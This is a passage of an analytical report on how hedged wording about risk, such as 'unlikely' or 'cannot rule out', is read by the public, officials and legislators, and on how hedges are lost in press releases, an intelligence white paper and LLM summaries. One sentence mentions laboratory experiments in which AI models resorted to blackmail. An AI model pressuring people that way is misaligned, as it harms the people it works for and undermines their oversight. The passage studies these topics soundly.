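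Juanchich argues for positive wording in the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025). She points out that communities cannot safely ignore a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise, and that calling it "unlikely" may make people less willing to prepare. That is a good reason to avoid "unlikely" for severe risks, but "a small possibility" slants readers towards the event, and a sceptical legislator could fairly object to it. Of the four phrases in the first experiment, "a small probability" came closest to balance, with 43% of readers giving reasons against the event and the rest giving reasons for it. A numerical range of 10–33% also turned readers' attention towards the event, so replacing words with numbers does not remove the slant.

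### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

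Across the four experiments, the vague statement reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect, while the range reduced it by only 0.15. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 with the vague statement and by a negligible 0.03 with the range. The pattern also held for statistics on migration, a contested subject in Britain. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the figure, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

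Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss of trust in an uncertain number is reasonable. More troubling, readers may have kept their trust because they paid little attention to the width of the range. One test article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and trust in the figure hardly changed. In another experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was.

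Some hedges had no detectable effect. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than readers who saw "116,000". A journalist who keeps the word "estimated" but cuts the range is therefore probably not conveying the uncertainty to readers.

The researchers also ran a trial on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw the rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty, and their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not fall significantly.

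Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found a similarly small effect for projections of deaths, which are closer to AI safety claims because many of those are forecasts. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which a range around predicted COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists generally.

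In these trust experiments, "verbal uncertainty" meant a statement that uncertainty existed, with no indication of how much. The experiments did not test words such as "likely". Of the hedges that AI companies use, "cannot rule out" is the most similar to the statement tested, so using it may lose a company some trust.

Readers seem to react worse to disagreement among experts than to a margin of error. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experiments. Most of the negative effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments that presented scientists as disagreeing, and none of those experiments found a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43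 articles and put the average effect of reported disagreement at −0.12 standard deviations. Uncertainty due to gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09. Both effects are small, and both average over studies that measured different things. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies.

Directionality can make readers see disagreement where there is none. In the 481-person experiment, participants imagined a scientist forecasting temperature rise at a round table. When the scientist called the rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others at the table, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". An AI lab that writes "unlikely" could therefore sound divided even if its researchers all accept a low estimate.

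### Readers with nothing to decide

Most of these readers were students, volunteers or members of online panels. In Juanchich and colleagues' 802-person experiment, 76% had never heard of the IPCC. Nobody in the main experiments had to vote on a bill or defend a budget, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. An official may read more carefully, know the scale already or telephone the author. An official may also have political reasons to prefer one reading, which a volunteer usually lacks. The topics were mostly climate, intelligence, health and economic statistics, so applying the results to AI requires assuming that people read claims about it in the same way. The findings are better evidence of how the public will interpret a warning than of how a regulator will. Hart and colleagues recommended that future research include decision-makers, who might reach different conclusions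 depending on the wording.

Verma, Howgego and Padma report that N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author who had helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no reason to change the summary's wording in response to the 24-country study. He said policymakers from 195 countries had understood the wording and none had "raised any serious objection". But people who don't realise they have misread a word have no reason to object, just as Sherman Kent's colleagues had none when they approved "serious possibility".

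## Experiments with officials and legislators

Officials, like other readers, can misread words that express uncertainty. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reviewed a plan for exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, but in writing they told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

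Researchers have run few experiments with policymakers, who are busy and hard to recruit. Most of these experiments took place where officials had already gathered, such as military colleges, development-bank workshops and a climate summit.

### Words or numbers in a military decision

Some intelligence experts fear that numerical probabilities look too precise and encourage rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials at two US military colleges. Most were lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

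In one scenario, the Islamic State was holding three American aid workers hostage in Syria, and special forces had rehearsed a rescue. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected compound, while others read that there was a 65% chance. The other risks also appeared either in words or as percentages. The officials then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the raid and for waiting for more information.

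Among 199 officials who read only this scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. A second sample of 208 officials read three scenarios, covering the raid, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Numbers again reduced support for the same version of the raid, by 0.92 points, but the average fall across all the scenarios was 0.10 points and not statistically significant. The results are good evidence that numbers do not make officials reckless, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that numbers make decision makers more cautious. That claim relies heavily on a much larger sample of the public.

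Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers reduced support for the raid. The numbers may have been worse news than the words they replaced. The researchers converted each word into a percentage near the middle of its range on a seven-step scale, but people don't usually read the words that way. The last column below gives typical readings from an earlier review, which the researchers used elsewhere in their analysis.

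| Event | Word shown | Number shown | Typical reading of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | "Likely" | 65% | 69% |
| If so, the soldiers can rescue them alive | "Very likely" | 80% | 85% |
| The raid harms civilians | "Unlikely" | 35% | 16% |

An official who multiplied the first two numbers would have put the chance of a successful rescue at 52%, while one who read the words in the typical way would have put it at 59%. The numbers also implied more than twice the risk to civilians. Officials who saw the numbers may therefore have been responding sensibly to a less attractive plan.

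The second experiment asked 208 officials to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials must make their own estimates when a hedge is too vague for the decision at hand. Some answered in percentages, and others chose among seven phrases. The researchers scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). Giving 80% to a false statement produces an error of 0.64 (0.8²), and giving it 95% produces 0.90.

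The average error was 14% larger for officials who used percentages than for those who used words, or 6% to 17% larger under other scoring methods. Officials who used percentages did worse because their answers were more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words. Among the more accurate half of the officials, the difference in error was not significant, so practice may fix the problem. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later found flaws in how 1,894 national security officials judged uncertainty, and reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

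### Climate negotiators and the model forecasts

The military scenarios were fictional, and the officials had no reason to have a view on them beforehand. Climate negotiators, by contrast, arrive at a summit with a national position and years of exposure to the science. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 UN conference that produced the Paris Agreement. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

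The interviewers first asked the policymakers to assume that every country would carry out its pledges on emissions, and then to estimate the probability that warming by 2100 would be less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C. Only 18% gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest. Experiments with doctors, lawyers and options traders have found similar errors. The median probability for warming below 2°C was 8%, although the agreement reached at the conference aimed to keep warming "well below 2°C".

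The interviewers then described one possible path for emissions after 2030 and showed a chart of the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it. Each policymaker saw the chart in one of three formats:

- a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the average
- the same box, with a dot for each model whose prediction fell outside it
- the same box, with a dot for every model

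Finally, they asked for the four probabilities again, this time taking the emissions path as given.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, another 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four answers. On average, the policymakers' final answers were still closer to their first answers than to the forecast. The following May, the researchers put the main questions to European MBA students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a mock climate negotiation. The students started with similar beliefs but moved further towards the forecast, and 25% adopted it almost exactly.

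A news story from Bocconi University, where Bosetti works, was headlined *It's Hard to Affect Policymakers with Climate Science Information*. The headline overstates the result, since about four in five policymakers moved at least part of the way toward what a single chart showed after seeing it.

Bosetti and colleagues offer three explanations for why policymakers moved less than students, and their data can't settle which is right:

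- **Confidence.** Policymakers were surer of their first answers, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 compared with 4 for students. Among those who were not negotiators, the more confident ones ended up further from the forecast. But negotiators stayed far from it whether or not they were confident.
- **National positions.** Negotiators may have been reluctant, consciously or not, to give an answer that departed from their country's position. This fits the finding that they ended up further from the forecast than other policymakers at the conference did.
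- **A different question.** Policymakers may have answered how much warming they expected overall, instead of how much they would expect if emissions followed the path on the chart. Someone who thought that path unrealistic would then have had good reason to depart from the forecast.

If the third explanation is right, the policymakers accepted the science but dropped the condition attached to it. Officials could make the same mistake with claims about AI. For example, an official with strong views about how companies deploy their models could easily describe the risk from the deployed product when asked about OpenAI's tests of a model without cyber safeguards.

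The researchers argue that everyone except climate scientists and people with private information about the models should rationally have adopted the forecast. That standard seems too strict. Thirty models can share the same errors, and an official who suspects this may reasonably think the true uncertainty is wider than the chart shows. But the students could have had the same doubt, so it doesn't explain why they moved further toward the forecast.

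Policymakers who saw a dot for every model were more likely to move their answers towards the forecast than those who saw only the box. Adding dots for just the outlying models made no difference, and the students reacted in much the same way to all three formats. The evidence that extra dots can overcome officials' resistance is thin. The benefit was significant when the researchers checked each temperature range for movement towards the forecast, but not on other measures, such as the overall distance between answer and forecast. There was also no benefit for warming above 4°C, the most dangerous outcome listed.

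The article also reports its samples inconsistently. It gives the number of students as 140 in one place and 113 in its methods section. It describes more than half of the policymakers as negotiators, but its table lists 104 of 217.

### Good news and wide margins of error

Officials sometimes change their first opinion. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with 400 people, mostly recruited through workshops and at the headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations.

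Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment, and assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then saw the results of two hypothetical studies and answered again. The researchers randomly made the results better or worse than each participant had expected. They also varied the confidence interval, a range around a result that is wider when the study is less precise.

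This design allowed them to compare people's revisions with the mathematically correct ones. The standard rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate),

where k is the weight the study deserves. It depends on the variance, a measure of how spread out the possible values are:

k = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result).

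Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds a rise of 4 points. If the study's variance is also 1, then k is 0.5 and the official should now expect 3 points. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 4, k falls to 0.2 and the official should expect only 2.4 points. An official who ignored the confidence interval would make the same revision in both cases.

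Participants gave more weight to good news than to bad news, and this result was significant in most of the tests. They also reacted too little to the width of the interval, but that result needs more caution because it was significant in only one of the three main tests. The data were noisy. Only 55% of the calculated weights were between 0 and 1, which means many people moved away from the evidence or overshot it.

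Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six studies to see the effect of the two biases over time. This person would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points, when the correct figure was 4.1. They would also be 95% sure that the true effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when the range should have been 3.2 points wide. The error in the estimate is modest, but the excess confidence is more worrying because it would make the person slower to respond to later and better studies.

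Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Their biases did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, but a sample with only about 80 policymakers could miss a moderate difference. They also gave new evidence more weight than researchers and aid staff did, whereas the Paris policymakers gave it less weight than the students did. The tasks differed in many ways, but one plausible reason for the contrast is that the workshop participants were judging a hypothetical school programme and had no national position to defend.

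Participants took uncertainty into account when money was involved. In another part of the study, 308 of them divided real funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Participants gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less when the results for them had wide intervals. They preferred precise evidence, although they did not adjust their beliefs correctly for imprecision.

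A follow-up with 877 online workers suggests that the format is part of the problem. The workers offered to pay more for a study with a 99% confidence interval than for an equally precise study with a 95% interval, so many evidently didn't understand what the intervals meant. They came closer to the correct valuation when they saw sample sizes instead. Nobody has shown that this would work for officials reading about AI, but a company that reports a rate of misbehaviour could easily add the number of tests it ran.

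Officials may use research readily when it offers a clear answer and an obvious next step. Vivalt and Coville describe two experiments that Hjort and colleagues ran with Brazilian mayors. In one, mayors were willing to pay for research findings. In the other, the researchers gave mayors evidence on how well reminder letters get people to pay their taxes, along with templates for the letters, and the information influenced what the mayors did. Warnings about AI rarely come with a measure that is as easy to adopt.

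*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports survey experiments in which the existing attitudes of 954 Danish politicians biased how they interpreted information on a politically divisive subject. The researchers had expected more evidence to weaken this bias, but it made the bias stronger. A politician who already dislikes a conclusion can use a hedge as a reason to dismiss it.

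### Emails to legislators about AI

In late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested what kind of message best gets legislators to look at a claim about AI. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

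The email came in three types, each with two versions, one presenting AI as a matter of technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics. The first type told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The second offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The third, a control, gave only background about the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers counted how many legislative offices clicked on the links, registered for a webinar on AI or attended it.

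*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well, regardless of the legislators' party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

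These percentages are relative to the control group. If 3% of offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring the rate to about 4%. Schiff and Schiff say the stories were as "persuasive" as expert information, but a click shows only that someone in the office was interested. That person may have been an assistant and may have disagreed with the page. The experiment also didn't vary how certain the claims sounded. Its best-known story described an arrest that had already happened, which needs far less hedging than a warning about what a future model could do.

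Emails about drug use and recovery produced a similar pattern. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to legislators. In the first two, legislators clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when the sender included a story about their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. Opening with a real incident might therefore help a researcher get legislators to read a hedged finding, though they may remember the incident without the hedge.

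### From attention to votes

*The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise affected legislators' positions on policy. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) used field experiments to study staff briefings, cues and group discussions, and found that information did affect the positions legislators took. Legislators may trust these sources more than a lobbyist, who is paid to reach a particular conclusion. If so, who delivers a hedged claim could matter more than its exact wording, and the staff memos that relay technical research to legislators would deserve more attention than they get.

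Testing legislators one at a time may also make them look worse informed than they are when they vote. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) found that legislators had no better learning skills than the general public but appeared to rely on accurate beliefs about policy by the time they voted on bills. It attributes this to the legislative process. A member who misreads "unlikely" may hear a correction in committee before the vote, but only if someone in the process knows the intended meaning.

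Party politics could weaken the safeguard. Early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines whether this will last, using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The survey reached fewer than 2% of state legislators, so it is weak evidence of what legislators in general think. If AI does become a partisan issue, the Danish result will be more relevant than the Brazilian one.

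None of these experiments varied a hedge in a claim about AI safety. Most gave participants a numerical forecast or effect size, whereas many AI warnings contain no number. An official who reads that a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability has no number to average with their existing opinion, so that opinion probably counts for even more than it did in Paris. Researchers could easily test this by sending legislative staff the same test result with "cannot rule out", with a probability range or with a plain statement of what the company had tested. They could then ask each reader how probable the danger was, how good the evidence was and whether the legislator should call a hearing.

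## Where hedges disappear between the study and the reader

In an experiment, researchers can make sure that an official sees the words "cannot rule out", but in practice a writer may have cut them before the claim reaches the official. To find where hedges are lost, researchers compare successive versions of a claim, usually in a scientific paper, the press release about it and the news stories that followed.

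### Comparing a claim with its restatement

Coders can detect a lost hedge by rating the same claim in two texts on a fixed scale and comparing the ratings. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to 462 press releases from 20 British universities and 668 news stories. The scale for causal claims runs from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", through "might increase" and "can increase", to "increases". A press release that says "increases" when the paper reports only an association counts as exaggerated.

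They also looked for advice that went further than the paper's, and for animal studies retold as findings about people. Such a retelling can drop the condition that the result was found in animals without changing how probable the claim sounds. Something similar would happen in AI safety if someone retold a laboratory test, such as the experiments in which models resorted to blackmail, as a finding about products in everyday use.

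The scheme uses the paper as its baseline, even if the paper overstates its own results. It also counts only claims that become stronger in the retelling, so it misses those that become weaker. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* pairs 800 findings with their retellings in news stories and tweets, and counts a change in either direction as misreporting.

### Exaggeration often starts in the press release

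Sumner's team found that 40% of the relevant press releases gave stronger advice than the paper, 33% made stronger causal claims, and 36% drew stronger conclusions about humans from animal research. Two later studies used the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers 534 releases from journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covers the same universities a few years later. The table shows how often news stories exaggerated when the press release did and when it did not.

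| | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims: release exaggerated | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Causal claims: release did not | 18% | 26% | 16% |
| Animal studies: release exaggerated | 86% | Too few cases | 72% |
| Animal studies: release did not | 10% | Too few cases | 9% |
| Advice: release exaggerated | 58% | 46% | 49% |
| Advice: release did not | 17% | 25% | 60% |

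The result for causal claims is very stable, but the result for advice isn't, probably because exaggerated advice was poorly defined. For example, if a paper linked chocolate to better health and a journalist warned readers not to eat too much of it, the coders had to count the warning as exaggeration.

These are correlations, and an exciting study may tempt both the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate. But when the press release didn't exaggerate the paper's claims, most journalists didn't either, so it seems unfair to blame the media for most of the exaggeration. Sam Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex fits this pattern because the amplification began with the company.

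Press officers seem to gain little by exaggerating. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims received news coverage, compared with 50% of the others, and the difference was not significant. However, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to receive coverage.

Comparing texts can show that a hedge was dropped, but not how that affected what readers believed. Bratton's team mention an experiment in which readers did not consistently distinguish "is associated with", "is linked to" and "might increase". Some of the changes that coders counted as exaggeration may therefore have made no difference to readers. When researchers stopped counting changes between these phrases in the 2011 data, the exaggeration rates fell, but news stories still tended to exaggerate when the press releases did.

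### Putting the caveats back

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to improve health news by suggesting edits to press releases. They randomly assigned 312 releases from nine British press offices to receive one of two suggestions, both, or neither. One suggestion was to word the main claim to match the evidence. The other was to add a separate statement about what the study could show, such as a warning that it was observational and could not establish cause. The press offices were free to refuse either edit.

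When the researchers tried to add a statement about cause to a press release, 15% of the resulting news stories contained one, compared with 10% for the other releases. The difference was not statistically significant. But press offices had rejected about four in ten of the suggested statements, and some releases in the other groups already had one. About 40% of the releases in the first group contained a statement when they went out, compared with 17% of the rest.

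The researchers therefore also sorted the stories by whether the release actually contained a statement. A statement appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in under 1% when it did not. This comparison is not randomised, but it fits the randomised result. If a statement in the release leads to one in about 20% of stories, then adding statements to an extra 23% of releases should raise the share of stories with one by 4.6 percentage points, and the actual difference was 5.

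Caveats did not reduce the releases' news coverage. In the unrandomised comparison, 66% of releases with a statement about cause made the news, compared with 52% of those without one. The 2016 study, which combined releases from universities and journals, also found no sign that caveats made journalists less likely to cover a release.

Four out of five stories omitted the separate statement of caution. Caution survived more often when it was part of the main claim. For observational studies, 64% of stories used cautious wording in their main claim when the press release had done so, compared with 34% when it had not. An AI company that wants journalists to keep a hedge should probably write "may have" in its headline and opening sentence instead of relying on a limitations paragraph further down.

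*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that press offices overstated causal claims less often after the 2014 study, although the timing alone does not prove that the study was responsible.

### Journalists add doubt as well

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, found that news stories sounded less certain, on average, than the abstracts of the papers they covered. This runs against the usual complaint that journalists strip out hedges.

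The researchers first asked trained readers to rate about 2,000 scientific findings for how certain each one sounded. The number of hedge words in a finding correlated with its rating at 0.55, so hedge counts explained only about 30% of the variation in ratings. Measuring lost caution by counting words like "may" and "could" will therefore miss a lot of it. For example, a sentence calling for more research into whether a relationship is causal expresses doubt but contains no words on the standard list of hedges.

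Pei and Jurgens then trained a language model on the ratings and used it to compare 6,586 findings in abstracts with the same findings in the news. Journalists expressed more uncertainty about probabilities and the size of effects, and were vaguer about numbers, perhaps writing "roughly" where the abstract gave an exact figure. But they tended to drop the scientists' own expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect".

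This result conflicts less with the press release studies than it seems to. For causal claims, those studies used the opening sentences of stories about observational health research, while Pei and Jurgens used findings from anywhere in a story and from many fields. They located the findings by searching for verbs such as "find" and "conclude", so they could easily have missed results stated as plain fact. They also compared the news with abstracts, which may already lack caveats found in the full paper. Their result is good evidence against the idea that journalists routinely remove all doubt, but weaker evidence about headlines and opening lines.

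### How "we judge" disappeared from the Iraq estimate

Phrases expressing the authors' own judgement also disappeared from a far more consequential document, a CIA white paper on Iraq's weapons programmes. American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of those programmes in October 2002. Three days later, about a week before Congress was to vote on the use of force, the CIA released the public white paper, with very similar key judgements.

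Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the classified and public versions of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons and found that the public version dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* also quoted both versions of the finding on chemical weapons production.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper | What changed |
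|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | A judgement became a fact |
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess" that Iraq has resumed making mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX | Iraq has resumed making chemical agents, "probably including" those four | More certain that production had resumed, less certain about which agents |
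| Chemical stockpile | Probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500, but with "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" | The warning about thin evidence disappeared, and so did the highest figure |
| Drones | Probably for biological attack, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological attack | The name and reasons of the dissenting agency disappeared |

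The white paper also left out a box of confidence ratings, in which the agencies had admitted to "low confidence" in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons. It added a phrase raising the possibility of biological attacks on the American homeland. But it omitted a claim that would have made Iraq look more dangerous, which was that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

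The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (July 2004) traced the white paper's missing hedges to an instruction about style. Work on the paper had begun in May 2002, before senators asked for the classified estimate. The intelligence officer in charge told the analyst drafting it to avoid "we" because he did not know whether the paper would name an author, and without one readers would not know who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below it was an assessment.

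The explanation is plausible, but it does not excuse the result. A 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt with words such as "apparently" and "probably". The committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

The white paper also obscured disagreement among the experts. It said that "most intelligence specialists" thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. But the four agencies that had analysed the full range of intelligence on the tubes were split two against two. One of the dissenters was the Department of Energy, which had the government's leading nuclear experts. Officials told the committee that publicly naming the dissenting agencies could have given Iraq a cover story.

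Whether politics also played a part is disputed. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. Prados later analysed declassified drafts and argues in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that the effort to win public support came before the intelligence findings, citing a July 2002 draft of the white paper. The early draft shows that the paper did not start out as a summary of the estimate, but it cannot show why each "we judge" was left out.

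Restoring every hedge would have made the white paper faithful to the estimate, but the estimate itself was badly wrong. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recounts the committee's finding that the estimate's main judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Some caveats in the body of the classified document were also missing from its opening key judgements, which stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A CIA analyst later told the committee that one of those caveats should have been included there. The omission mattered because, as a State Department analyst pointed out, many readers never get beyond the key judgements.

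The comparison also doesn't show how much the missing words affected the vote. Senators on the intelligence committee had requested the classified version, and a legislator who already favoured war might have supported it whether or not the text said "we judge".

### Language models as summarisers

A legislative aide with an hour to read a 200-page report might ask a language model to summarize it. The qualifications the aide sees then depend on the model's summary rather than a press officer's.

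Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested this with 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients in general
- moving from the past tense to the present, so that "the drug reduced" becomes "the drug reduces"
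- turning a finding into a recommendation

The worst models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Anthropic's Claude models did best. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by experts for a medical journal's review service.

ChatGPT-4o overgeneralised 45% of medical abstracts when asked simply to summarise them, and 60% when told to avoid inaccuracies. Adding "be accurate" to a request may therefore not protect the hedges.

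The coding scheme was strict and counted even changes of tense, which are often harmless. Of the original abstracts, 54% already contained a broad conclusion of some kind. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader claims went beyond the source, not whether they were true. They ran their last tests in March 2025, so the models are now old.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested five more models, most of them small, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.5. Each model had to rewrite only one sentence, which is easier than summarising a report. When paraphrasing scientific findings, the models still changed how certain the sentence sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases. When asked to write for *The New York Times*, the Gemini and Claude models changed the certainty about 75% of the time, often by using phrases such as "researchers have discovered".

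These figures include changes in both directions, but most of the models raised a claim's certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiologist listed lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a scan, and a model's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

When the Claude model rewrote the medical sentences repeatedly, it raised the certainty of 20% of them on the first pass and 40% by the fifth. For scientific findings, most of the change happened on the first pass. A claim about AI could go through several such passes if a journalist, a lobbyist and a legislative aide each used a model to condense the previous person's text.

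Another language model judged whether the certainty had changed. Its judgements were closer to human readers' average judgement than a typical reader's were, so it was a reasonable substitute for them. But the readers often disagreed with one another, which suggests that many of the changes were slight.

Better instructions reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. The two studies conflict on whether making output less random helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer overgeneralisations when they set models to produce the least random output, while Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next word made models convey certainty less faithfully. An aide would do better to ask for the original wording of every sentence that gives a probability, a condition or a limit on the evidence, and check those sentences in the report.

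### Language models as readers of hedges

A model can also keep a hedge but give it a different meaning. Ballon, in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, reports that a team at the University of Southern California compared the probabilities that several models and people attached to 17 common phrases, and that the models differed significantly from people on 13. One of the researchers, Kejriwal (2026), in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance when a human reader assumes about 65%.

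Models and people can attach different numbers to words such as "likely", which matters if an aide asks a model to turn a report's words into numbers. On the British intelligence scale, "likely" stops at 75%, so a model that converted it to 80% would strengthen the claim, though the claim would still look hedged. Models and people agreed much more closely on extreme phrases such as "almost certain". The researchers tested GPT-4 and other models of its generation, and the older GPT-3.5 was sometimes closer to people than GPT-4 was.

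At least one newer model handles likelihood much better. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. Each model chose one term for how likely the event was, from a list like the climate panel's, and another for how certain the prediction was. The scores ran from 0 to 1 and mainly measured whether a model used stronger words for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on certainty, and no other model scored higher on either.

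To describe certainty, the models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the predictions were tightly clustered or more spread out. Stating the spread directly did not help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic. An aide who relied on such a model could get a fair idea of how probable a danger was but be misled about how good the evidence was.

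The low score is partly due to the test. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured spread differently, GPT-5.4's score for certainty rose to 0.57. Even the most uncertain simulated predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, which a careful human might also call "somewhat certain".

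## How AI assessments word their uncertainty, and what officials make of it

Instead of relying on press releases or chatbots, legislators can turn to assessments written for governments. Two international ones appeared in 2026. One, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The other comes from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two other panel members were senior advisers to his report. Officials should therefore not treat agreement between the two assessments as fully independent confirmation.

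### The International AI Safety Report

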